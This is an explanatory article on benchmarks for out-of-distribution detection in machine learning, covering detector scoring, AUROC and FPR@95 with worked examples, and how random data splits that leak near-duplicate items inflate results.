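# Benchmarks for Out-of-Distribution Detection: How to Split the Data and Report Uncertainty

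## What does an OOD detection benchmark measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will therefore assign a photograph of anything else to one of those ten, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Their paper coined the name of the task, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

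A hospital might use a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. If somebody uploads an X-ray of a wrist, the classifier still labels it "COVID" or "no COVID" because it has no class for wrists. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each image an OOD score, which is higher for more unusual images. If the score passes a threshold, the detector flags the image for a radiologist to check. Ordinary chest X-rays, which the system is meant to handle, are the in-distribution (ID) data and should pass without a flag. OpenOOD (2022), a public codebase of detectors and benchmarks, includes almost exactly this case, with COVID chest X-rays as ID data and bone X-rays, CT scans, handwritten digits and everyday photographs as OOD data.

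### Five roles for the data

A benchmark simulates the hospital using data in five roles. The current version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), takes the data for most of these roles from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Role | In the hospital | In the CIFAR-10 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier training set | Labelled chest X-rays | 50,000 training images |
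| Fit set, from which the detector learns what is normal | Usually the same X-rays | The same images |
| Threshold-setting data | Further chest X-rays | No separate set; 1,000 held-out images serve for tuning |
| ID test set | Chest X-rays new to the system | 9,000 other images |
| OOD test set | Wrists, CT scans | Six other datasets |

The classifier training set and the fit set may overlap completely, but neither may share an image with the ID test set. If a test image is also in the fit set, a detector that stores its fit images will measure a distance of zero between the image and its copy, making the image look more normal than any new X-ray could. The data used to set the threshold must also be separate from the fit set. If the hospital picks its threshold from scores on the fit set, which are lower than scores on new images, the threshold will be too low and the detector will flag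 more good X-rays than intended.

The OOD test set must contain no ID content. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, removed 1,207 images from one OOD dataset, Tiny ImageNet, because they showed things from the classes of CIFAR-10, the ID dataset. ID test sets can also contain OOD images. The most popular large benchmarks take their ID test images from the validation set of ImageNet-1K, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) identifies 655 images in that validation set that belong to none of the classes.

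Some detectors also learn from example OOD images. Those examples must share no categories with the OOD test set, or the task becomes ordinary classification of familiar classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first version of OpenOOD broke this rule. They also warn against tuning a detector on the OOD test data.

### Three detectors

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. The softmax is the last step of a classifier, which turns its raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. MSP takes the largest of these as the classifier's confidence and uses one minus that confidence as the OOD score.

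The Mahalanobis detector of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, works on features, the list of numbers $f(x)$ that a late layer of the network computes for an input $x$. From the fit set it estimates a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, which describes how widely the features spread around those means and in which directions. The score is the squared distance to the closest class mean, in units of that spread:

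$$s(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

(Lee and colleagues use the negative of this, as a measure of normality. Their full method also perturbs the input and combines several layers.)

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector does not require each class to form a bell-shaped cloud. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scale every feature vector to length one, store the vectors of the whole fit set, and score an input by its distance to the k-th closest stored vector. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes.

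Mahalanobis distance and kNN distance both measure how close an image is to the fit set. Changing the fit set changes their scores, even if the classifier stays the same. MSP computes no distances, and the ID data affect it only through the classifier's training. If the ID test images are unusually close to the fit images, the two distance detectors therefore benefit directly, while MSP benefits only to the extent that the classifier has become more confident near its training images.

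### AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

A benchmark runs the detector on both test sets and compares the two piles of scores. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD item scores higher than a random ID item, ties counting half. With ID scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and OOD scores $o_1,\dots,o_m$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\mathbf{1}(o_j > s_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(o_j = s_i)\Big]$$

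Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR@95 is the share of OOD items that the detector accepts as ID at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID items, so lower is better. Benchmarks usually set that threshold using the ID test scores. A hospital using the detector has to fix its threshold in advance, so it needs separate data to set it.

Suppose detector A gives twenty ID images the scores 1 through 20 and five OOD images the scores 12, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. That makes 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. A pair counts as one point if the OOD image has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie. The OOD score of 12 is higher than eleven ID scores and ties with one, which gives 11.5 points. The 18.5 adds 18 points, and the other three scores add 20 each. The total is 11.5 + 18 + 60 = 89.5, so the AUROC is 89.5%. For FPR@95, the detector must accept nineteen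 of the twenty ID images, which means accepting every image with a score up to 19. This includes the OOD images at 12 and 18.5, so the FPR@95 is two out of five, or 40%.

Detector B gives the ID images the same scores as A does, and gives the OOD images 3, 25, 30, 35 and 40. Its AUROC is (2.5 + 80)/100 = 82.5%, which is worse than A's, but its FPR@95 is one in five, or 20%, which is better. The two metrics rank the detectors differently because B misses one OOD image badly, while A misses two less badly. AUROC depends on how far into the range of ID scores a missed image falls, whereas FPR@95 only counts the misses.

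AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an overconfident classifier can still have a high AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was 91% confident about noise, but it was even more confident about most real digits, and MSP separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC also doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are. If one X-ray in a thousand shows a wrist instead of a chest, a threshold that accepts 95% of chest X-rays produces about fifty false alarms for each wrist X-ray, whatever the AUROC.

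The ranking of two detectors on FPR@95 can depend on which class a paper counts as positive, so it is worth checking. Yang and colleagues count ID items as positives, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues (2024) count OOD items as positives but keep the phrase "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". Taken literally, that is the share of ID items flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD items. With only five OOD images, a detector has to catch all five to reach 95%. Detector A must then flag every score from 12 upwards, which includes nine of the twenty ID images (45%), and detector B must flag every score from 3 upwards, which includes 90% of them. B is now much worse than A, although it was better under the first definition. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) instead write "95% true negative rate", presumably by mistake, since with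 OOD items as positives this would fix the false positive rate at 5% for every detector. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the two classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

### Near-OOD, far-OOD and the OpenOOD protocol

A benchmark usually treats one whole dataset as ID and other datasets, with no classes in common, as OOD. When only one dataset is available, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to leave some classes out of training and use them as the OOD data. This keeps camera, resolution and style the same across the ID and OOD data, but it also makes the problem smaller, which is why Zhang and colleagues prefer whole datasets.

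Datasets can differ in style as well as subject. Handwritten digits are white strokes on black, and a detector can tell them from colour photographs without recognising what either shows. Researchers therefore divide OOD data into near-OOD and far-OOD. Yang and colleagues define near-OOD sets as those that differ from the ID set only in what the images depict, and far-OOD sets as those that also differ obviously in style. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5 are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets are two digit datasets, a texture dataset and a scene dataset.

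The definition is hard to apply to ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other images count as similar, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. In 2022, the far-OOD group for ImageNet-1K consisted of textures and two sets of digits. In v1.5, it contains the textures, a set of plants and animals called iNaturalist, and a varied set called OpenImage-O. On ImageNet, near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD partly because the datasets were grouped by difficulty. Work from 2026 still uses this grouping, including *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also applies it to medical images and to pictures of foods such as almonds and wheat, and adds a third group, "extreme-OOD".

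The choice of OOD data can matter more than the choice of detector. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reaches an AUROC of 100.00% against handwritten digits and 91.81% against CIFAR-100. Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on five OOD sets, using one CIFAR-10 classifier. Its FPR@95 was 6% on one set of scene photographs and 84% on another. It beat kNN on three of the five sets, so a test on those three alone would have ranked it above kNN, but its average FPR@95 over all five was worse, at 38% compared with 29% for kNN.

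Benchmark designers also choose what counts as ID. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and re-collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the ID test set, reasoning that these pictures still show the same classes. With the same classifier, the near-OOD AUROC of the MSP detector fell from 76.02% to 60.79%.

OpenOOD fixes these choices so that everyone makes the same ones, and averages the AUROC over the datasets in each group. Every dataset has equal weight: in the near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K, a hand-checked set of 5,879 images counts as much as a set of 49,000. For the three detectors above, Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs, in percent:

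| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| kNN | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

On CIFAR-10, kNN leads on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, it beats MSP by five points on far-OOD data but trails MSP by five points on near-OOD data.

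The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three training runs of the classifier. They measure how much the results vary when the network is retrained and tested on the same images, but not how much they would vary with different test images. The ImageNet-1K columns have no such figures because the benchmark uses a single pretrained classifier for these detectors.

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) hosts six public leaderboards. The ImageNet-1K leaderboard, as Zhang and colleagues showed it in 2023, ranks entries by near-OOD AUROC and gives each a point estimate, a single number with no statement of its uncertainty. The entries in second, third and fourth place scored 80.09, 79.94 and 79.81. A reader cannot tell from these scores whether the order would hold on a new sample of photographs. Version 1.5 was still the latest release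 in June 2026, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automated copy of the project's page.

### Bias and noise

A reported AUROC can miss the value that the detector would achieve in use for two quite different reasons:

$$\text{reported AUROC} = \text{AUROC in use} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Noise comes from the random choice of test images. In the example above, replacing the ID image that scored 19 with one that scores 17.5 raises detector A's AUROC from 89.5% to 90.5%, even though the detector is the same. Its FPR@95 falls from 40% to 20%, because the threshold drops to 18 and the OOD image at 18.5 no longer passes as ID. Results vary less from one sample of test images to another when the samples are larger.

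Benchmark scores can also be biased, meaning that they settle on the wrong value as the test set grows. Suppose that a tenth of the OOD test set consists of ID images. A perfect detector ranks the true OOD images above every ID image but can do no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. It would still be 95% with a million images. A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. As the data grew, the interval for this detector's AUROC would narrow around 95% and exclude the correct value of 100%.

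Carefully checking every image removes contamination but leaves few images, and a score on 655 images is noisier than one on 49,000. According to *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, contamination is a much greater risk for near-OOD sets than for far-OOD ones.

The way the data are split mainly affects bias. Suppose the hospital has ten chest X-rays from each patient and randomly splits the images between the fit set and the ID test set. Nearly every test image then has a similar image from the same patient in the fit set, which would not be true of images from a new patient. As a result, the kNN distances of the ID test images are too small and the AUROC is too high. Adding ten times as many patients and splitting their images the same way would not correct this bias, and a confidence interval would not reveal it, because it accounts only for noise. The split also has some effect on noise. If the hospital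 holds out whole patients but only five of them, the result will depend a good deal on which five.

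## Why does a random split favour some detectors over others?

A random split assigns each item individually to the fit set or the test sets by chance. In the hospital example, this put X-rays of the same patient in both the fit and test sets. The kNN detector's AUROC was then too high, because in-distribution test items had close matches in the fit set, while the OOD items came from elsewhere and did not. Detectors that don't use nearby items gain little from a random split, so it can change the ranking of detectors as well as their scores.

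### How neighbours lower the ID scores

Items that lie close together in a source tend to be alike. This is called spatial autocorrelation when "close" refers to space, and serial autocorrelation when it refers to time or text order. Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation*, quote the geographer Waldo Tobler's rule that "near things are more related than distant things". For a feature $x$ measured along a source, the autocorrelation at distance $h$ is

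$$\rho(h) = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_t,\,x_{t+h})}{\text{Var}(x_t)}$$

It is 1 if items $h$ apart always match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the feature has the same mean and the same variance $\sigma^2$ throughout the source, then

$$E\big[(x_t - x_{t+h})^2\big] = 2\sigma^2\,(1-\rho(h))$$

With an autocorrelation of 0.9, the expected squared difference between two items is a tenth of that between unrelated items, so they are typically about a third as far apart. For an OOD detector, the relevant $x$ is whatever the detector measures distance on, usually the features from a late layer of the network. Neighbouring video frames can differ in many pixels and still have almost the same features.

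A random split rarely separates an item from all its neighbours. If 70% of items go into the fit set, an item with one neighbour on each side has a 91% chance ($1 - 0.3^2$) of having at least one of them in that set. The hospital has ten X-rays per patient, so the chance that the fit set contains another X-ray from the same patient as a given test X-ray is more than 99.99%.

Sensor recordings can be worse, because researchers often cut them into overlapping windows. *Too Good To Be True* (2023), a paper on recognising activities such as walking from sensor readings, gives the example of a test window when the windows just before and after it are both in the training set. If the windows overlap by half, those two contain every reading in the test window. Neighbouring windows are similar even when they don't overlap, since somebody walking in one is usually walking in the next. *Description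 of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021) calls the result "neighborhood bias". *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (2019) reports that it raised the scores of activity classifiers by about 10%, or 16% with overlapping windows.

In classification, a neighbour in the training set helps a model because it usually has the same label as the test item. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, compare the effect to testing a model on its own training data. An OOD detector has no label to copy, so a neighbour helps only by shortening the test item's distance to the training data, and only when the test item is ID. The size of the effect in classification is therefore a poor guide to its size in OOD detection.

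Holding out neighbours also shrinks the training set, which could lower a score by itself. Pohjankukka and colleagues checked this while predicting soil properties and harvester damage from map data with a nearest-neighbour method. Ordinary cross-validation, which rotates a random split so that every item gets tested, was up to 40% more optimistic than a version that dropped training points near the test points. When they dropped the same number of training points at random, performance barely changed.

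### Five regions on a line

A small example shows how the ranking can reverse. The ID items lie on a line in five regions, centred at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each region has three items, one at the centre and one a unit away on each side. The OOD items are at −6, 5, 25 and 46. Detector A scores an item by its distance to the nearest item in the fit set, and detector B by its distance to the mean of that set.

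Suppose the split puts the five centre items in the ID test set and the other ten in the fit set, whose mean is 20. The scores are:

| Test item | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID, 0 | 1 | 20 |
| ID, 10 | 1 | 10 |
| ID, 20 | 1 | 0 |
| ID, 30 | 1 | 10 |
| ID, 40 | 1 | 20 |
| OOD, −6 | 5 | 26 |
| OOD, 5 | 4 | 15 |
| OOD, 25 | 4 | 5 |
| OOD, 46 | 5 | 26 |

Detector A scores every OOD item above every ID item, so its AUROC is 1.00. Detector B scores the OOD items at −6 and 46 above all five ID items, the one at 5 above three, and the one at 25 above only the ID item at the centre of the line. B ranks 14 of the 20 pairs correctly, giving an AUROC of 0.70.

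The choice of the centre items hardly matters. There are 3,003 ways to pick five test items out of fifteen, and 89% of them leave at least one fit item in every region. In those splits, each ID test item is at most 2 units from a fit item, while each OOD item is at least 4 units from any fit item, so A still scores 1.00.

We now hold out one whole region at a time. When we hold out the region at 10, the fit set is the twelve items in the other four regions, and its mean is 22.5.

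| Test item | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID, 9 | 8 | 13.5 |
| ID, 10 | 9 | 12.5 |
| ID, 11 | 8 | 11.5 |
| OOD, −6 | 5 | 28.5 |
| OOD, 5 | 4 | 17.5 |
| OOD, 25 | 4 | 2.5 |
| OOD, 46 | 5 | 23.5 |

Detector A now gets every pair wrong, for an AUROC of 0. Detector B gets nine of the twelve pairs right, because three of the four OOD items are further from the mean than the whole held-out region is. Its AUROC is 0.75. Repeating this for each region gives:

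| Held-out region | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.575 |

Detector A's AUROC was 0.30 higher than B's when the test items had neighbours in the fit set, but 0.475 lower when they had none. B's AUROC also fell, from 0.70 to 0.575, partly because leaving out a region at one end moves the fit set's mean away from that region.

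The example exaggerates the effect because its regions are so isolated. Each region is 8 units from the next, while every OOD item is only 4 or 5 units from some region. Detector A therefore scores a new ID region as more unusual than the OOD items, so it does much worse than chance. If the regions instead ran together, with centres 3 units apart, and the OOD items lay 5 units beyond each end of the line, A would score 1.00 under both splits. Most real sources are less isolated than the regions in the example, as with a new patient's chest X-ray, which looks a lot like other people's.

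### Which detectors gain most?

For a kNN detector, the gain depends on k. Suppose detector A used the distance to the third-nearest fit item instead of the nearest. Each region has only two fit items when the centres are held out, so a centre's third-nearest fit item is always in another region, 9 units away. A's AUROC on the centre items would be 0.50 instead of 1.00, and A would rank below B even on the same split.

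The same applies to the hospital. A test X-ray has at most nine others from the same patient in the fit set. With k = 1 or k = 5, those nine can determine its score. With k = 50, which Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbours always include X-rays from other patients, and the nine lower the score only slightly. In a long video, however, a single frame may have hundreds of near-copies.

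The Mahalanobis detector summarises the fit set by its class means and a covariance matrix, so a single neighbour has little influence if the fit set is large. With few fit items and many features, however, the covariance matrix adapts to the particular items in the fit set. For a single class with normally distributed features, $n$ fit items and $d$ features, the average squared distances are

$$\text{fit items: } \frac{d(n-1)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{new items: } \frac{d(n^2-1)}{n(n-d-2)}$$

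With 500 features and 1,000 fit items, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 500 for a fit item and 1,004 for a new one. A test item almost identical to a fit item would get about half the squared distance of a new item. With 50,000 fit items, the gap is only 1%. Such near-duplicates may therefore barely affect Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 but distort it substantially on a small medical dataset.

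### Exact copies in ADBench

An identical copy is the closest possible neighbour, and the popular benchmark ADBench contains many of them. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *ADBench* for anomaly detection, the search for unusual items in a body of data. It includes 47 classical datasets in table form, such as medical and financial records. In October 2026, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) reported in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* that the benchmark's official code can put copies of the same row in both the training and test sets. If a dataset has fewer than 1,000 rows, the code draws rows with replacement until it has exactly 1,000 before splitting them.

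In 12 of the 47 datasets, test rows can have copies in the training set. If 1,000 rows are drawn with replacement from a dataset's $n$ original rows and 700 of them go into the training set, the chance that a test row has a copy there is about $1-(1-1/n)^{700}$. For a dataset of 214 glass samples this gives 96%, and Bershtman and Cohen measured 95.1%.

They ran the code in two regimes. In the clean regime, the training set contains only normal items, like the fit set in OOD detection. On average over the twelve datasets, 91.5% of the normal test items had an identical copy in the training set, and no anomaly did. In the contaminated regime, the training set also contains anomalies, and 88.5% of all test items had an identical copy in it.

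In the clean regime, a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training item gives every twinned item a score of zero. Suppose a share $t$ of the normal test items have twins, and the detector's AUROC on the remaining items is $a$. Provided that no anomaly coincides with a training item, the reported figure is

$$\text{AUROC} = t + (1-t)\,a$$

With $t$ = 91.5%, a detector whose AUROC should be 70% appears to reach 97.5%. The leak also shrinks the differences between such detectors, so a real gap of 10 points would appear as less than one point. Bershtman and Cohen likewise argue that the leak raises the scores of distance-based and density-based detectors, but they give no before-and-after scores for the clean regime.

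For the contaminated regime, a comparison is possible because both papers list an AUROC for every dataset. Han and colleagues used the official code, while Bershtman and Cohen kept the small datasets at their natural size. Both ran the following three detectors with default settings:

- The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely the data are packed around an item with how densely they are packed around its neighbours.
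- An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an item from the rest.
- HBOS uses a histogram of each feature to check how common the item's values are.

Averaging the published AUROCs, in percent, gives:

| Detector | 12 small datasets, with copies (Han and colleagues) | The same 12, without copies (Bershtman and Cohen) | 21 medium datasets (Han and colleagues) | The same 21 (Bershtman and Cohen) |
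|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 59.7 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| Isolation forest | 79.6 | 80.8 | 72.5 | 72.4 |
| HBOS | 79.1 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 69.3 |

The medium datasets have between 1,000 and 10,000 rows, so neither paper resampled them, and the two papers' results on them agree to within half a point. On the small datasets, LOF's score differs by almost 15 points between the papers, while the other two detectors' scores barely change. The copies are the most likely reason, although the papers also used different random splits.

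The copies made LOF look worse, the opposite of their effect in the five-region example. In the contaminated regime, the training data includes copies of anomalies too. A dataset of 129 wines grows to 1,000 rows, so a test anomaly has about five copies in the training data and appears to be in a crowded neighbourhood. Han and colleagues found in a separate experiment that duplicating anomalies harms detectors that learn without labels. On the wine data, isolation forest scores 80.4 to LOF's 37.7 with the copies, and 86.5 to LOF's 91.5 without them. This reversal calls for some caution because the dataset contains only ten anomalies.

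*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds copies, like those in ADBench, in the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets for classifying time series. In 17 of the datasets, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In one of these, PowerCons, 37% of the test series are copies. The copies raise a classifier's accuracy on several datasets. Another 24 datasets divide their sources, such as the people recorded, in a way that does not suit the task. For 65 datasets, the information needed to check the sources is missing.

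### When does the argument fail?

A random split is fine if the items are independent, because the autocorrelation is then zero and an ID test item is no closer to its nearest fit item than any new ID item would be. Mahoney and colleagues make the same point about prediction models. The concern about random splits is greatest for benchmarks that cut many items from each scan, recording or document, and smaller for collections of unrelated photographs.

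A random split also does little harm if the detector is insensitive to local distance. HBOS and isolation forest were nearly insensitive to it in ADBench, and so is a kNN detector whose k is much larger than the number of similar items. A benchmark that compares only such detectors may produce nearly the same ranking under either split.

The argument also depends on OOD items having no close neighbours in the fit set, which may not be true if they come from the same sources as the ID items. Suppose a benchmark treats healthy tissue as ID and tumours as OOD, and takes both from the same patients' scans. Under a random split, tumour images share the patient's anatomy and the scanner settings with images in the fit set, so their scores fall as well, and the AUROC could move in either direction.

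Neighbours of test items in the fit set are leakage only if the detector won't have such neighbours when it is deployed. In one of its settings, *On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) samples the training data with replacement from a whole dataset and tests on that same dataset, so about 63% of the test items are also in the training set. This is reasonable for an analyst searching for anomalies in records already on file, but it would be misleading for a hospital that wants to know how its detector will handle next year's patients.

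## How much do results change when the split changes?

Several research groups have trained the same models under a random split and under one that keeps neighbouring items together. Scores differed by between zero and about 40 percentage points. Almost all of these experiments tested classifiers. None appears to have tested standard OOD detectors such as MSP, Mahalanobis and kNN under both kinds of split, so the evidence for OOD benchmarks is indirect. Some experiments used contiguous splits, while others used grouped splits, which hold out everything from a given person, device or study.

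### Patches cut from one scene

Changing the split affects results most for hyperspectral images, which record each pixel's brightness at a hundred or more wavelengths instead of three. A classifier uses these measurements to identify what is on the ground at each pixel. Researchers often have only one scene, so they take both training and test pixels from it, usually at random.

Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, compared a random split with a contiguous one on Salinas, a farmland scene with 54,129 labelled pixels in 16 classes. Under the random split, 47.69% of the test pixels touched a training pixel. The contiguous split divided the scene into chunks and discarded the pixels between them, so no test pixel touched a training pixel. They trained ten models under each split, with 90 tuning trials and five training runs per model. The score was macro-F1,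 which balances missed pixels against false alarms within each class and weights all classes equally. With equal amounts of training data, the ten models averaged 0.926 under the random split and 0.779 under the contiguous one.

Leakage does not explain all of that 0.147 drop. Many of the models read a small patch around each pixel, so Faghih and colleagues removed contiguous test pixels whose patches reached into another part of the split. Those pixels were easier than average, so removing them made the contiguous test harder. A nearest-neighbour classifier provides a simpler check because it uses no patches. It gives each test pixel the label of the training pixel with the most similar spectrum, and its score fell from 0.929 to 0.819. Of the models in the experiment, it is the most similar to a kNN detector.

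Two other studies used a scene of the University of Pavia, with nine classes. Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, trained six models on patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Under the random split, training patches of the same class covered 45% of the area of the test patches. Under a split that kept training and test pixels further apart, they covered less than 2%. The accuracies below are averages over ten runs, in percent, with standard deviations:

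| Model | Random split | Separated split | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 62.15 ± 1.68 | 51.25 ± 5.43 | 10.90 |
| Simple neural network (MLP) | 69.50 ± 3.22 | 50.15 ± 6.91 | 19.35 |
| MorpMamba | 81.07 ± 3.65 | 48.45 ± 9.26 | 32.62 |
| 2D convolutional network | 86.97 ± 3.27 | 48.16 ± 5.96 | 38.81 |
| Vision transformer | 91.78 ± 1.30 | 51.07 ± 7.42 | 40.71 |
| 3D convolutional network | 96.17 ± 0.80 | 55.20 ± 9.21 | 40.97 |

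The four models designed to use the spatial layout of a patch lost 33 to 41 points, while the SVM and the MLP lost 11 and 19. Larger patches make the problem worse because the overlap under the random split rises from 23% with 5 × 5 patches to 77% with 19 × 19 patches. But some of the drop probably occurred because each class had only 94 training pixels, and pixels from a few places show less of a class's variety than pixels from all over the scene.

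Overlapping patches are not necessary for a large gap. El-Hajri, Karrakchou and Mousist (2026), in *Adaptive Band Selection for Hyperspectral Classification with Spatially Disjoint Evaluation*, report two gaps on the Pavia scene, both measured against a strict split that assigned whole blocks of pixels to training or testing and discarded the pixels along the boundaries:

- A classifier that reads 17 × 17 patches scored 30.56 points higher under a random split. Its accuracy on the strict split was 69.35%, so the random split must have given about 99.9%.
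- A model that reads one pixel at a time scored 36.91 points higher under a split that kept the training and test pixels separate but let them touch.

The two gaps come from different models and different splits, so they do not show that the single-pixel model was more sensitive to the split. But that model's input includes no neighbouring pixels, so shared patches cannot explain its gap.

### Overlapping windows in a recording

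Researchers cut sensor recordings into windows of $L$ readings, starting a new window every $s$ readings. If one window covers readings 1 to $L$, the next covers readings $s+1$ to $L+s$. They share readings $s+1$ to $L$, which is $L-s$ of them, so for $s \le L$ the overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{L-s}{L}$$

With 700 readings per window and a step of one reading, consecutive windows share 99.86% of their readings. Each window in the middle of the recording shares at least one reading with the 699 windows before it and the 699 after it. A random split will therefore almost certainly put near-copies of every test window into the training set.

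Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, located smartphones in a disused silver mine from small distortions in Earth's magnetic field. They trained 112 configurations of a neural network under three splits and measured precision, the share of the network's predictions for a location that are correct, averaged over 95 locations and walking directions. Median precision was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 when the test recordings came from a new phone, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new.

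These drops reflect both leakage and real change, because a new phone has a different sensor and a new person walks differently. To study the effect of overlap, Platte and colleagues compared configurations that differed only in their step. For windows of 700 readings, steps of 2, 20 and 100 give overlaps of 99.7%, 97.1% and 85.7%. Under the random split, raising the step from 2 to 20 lowered precision by a median of 0.042, and raising it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. But a step of 100 produces a fiftieth as many training windows as a step of 2, which could lower precision without any leakage. For the grouped splits they compared only steps of 1 and 2, which differed by at most 0.011, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of less overlap from the effect of fewer training windows.

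### Which score is closer to the truth?

A contiguous split may give a lower score because it is too pessimistic, so the lower score alone does not prove that the random split was wrong. One way to tell which split is more accurate is to check both against a separate test set. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (Patil, Jain and Krishnan, 2026) did this for object detection, the task of finding and labelling things in a picture. Its structured split, SASP, uses a pretrained image network to group similar-looking images and keeps each group on one side of the split. SASP also keeps images from the same video together when the dataset records which video they came from.

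The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100, for the same model and training method under each split:

| Dataset | Split | Validation score | Test score | Validation minus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | Random | 80.0 | 61.5 | 18.5 |
| Wheat heads | Structured | 70.0 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| Drone videos | Random | 38.0 | 29.1 | 8.9 |
| Drone videos | Structured | 30.6 | 29.2 | 1.4 |
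| Blood cells | Random | 92.4 | 85.6 | 6.8 |
| Blood cells | Structured | 87.2 | 87.5 | −0.3 |

On all three datasets, the random split gave a much higher validation score but no better test score. The structured split's validation scores were closer to the test scores each time. On wheat, its validation score was still 7.5 points above the test score, probably because the test images came from Asian regions missing from the rest of the data. Patil and colleagues report no spread for any of these figures, but the random split's errors are large enough that small variations between runs would not change the overall result.

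### Smaller effects

Other experiments found much smaller differences. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, tested leukaemia detection on 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people. A frozen, pretrained image network turned each image into features for two standard classifiers. Their AUROCs were 0.920 and 0.916 when cells from the same person could be on both sides of the split, and 0.880 and 0.878 when they could not. Albzour reports an inflation of 0.039 for both classifiers.

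This experiment resembles OOD detection more than most experiments do, because it uses AUROC and many OOD detectors also work on fixed features. Albzour expects a larger effect for networks that adapt their features during training, but did not test this. On a separate set of cells from 28 other people, the same two types of classifier reached 0.744 and 0.781. Moving to that set lowered their scores more than changing the split did, so a split by person can still give an optimistic score.

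*A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) compares models that recognise physical activities from sensor readings. Splitting by person lowered one network's macro-F1 from 0.967 to 0.935. In *bioLeak*, a paper on a software package for finding leakage, Korkmaz (2026) predicted three-year survival from the gene activity of 2,015 ovarian cancer samples. The AUROC was 0.717 with a random split and 0.682 when whole studies were held out.

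Korkmaz also reports simulations in which "subject overlap" raised AUROC by an average of 0.089. The simulations used the same grouped split throughout and introduced the leak by adding a feature containing each subject's average outcome, so the figure does not measure the effect of changing the split.

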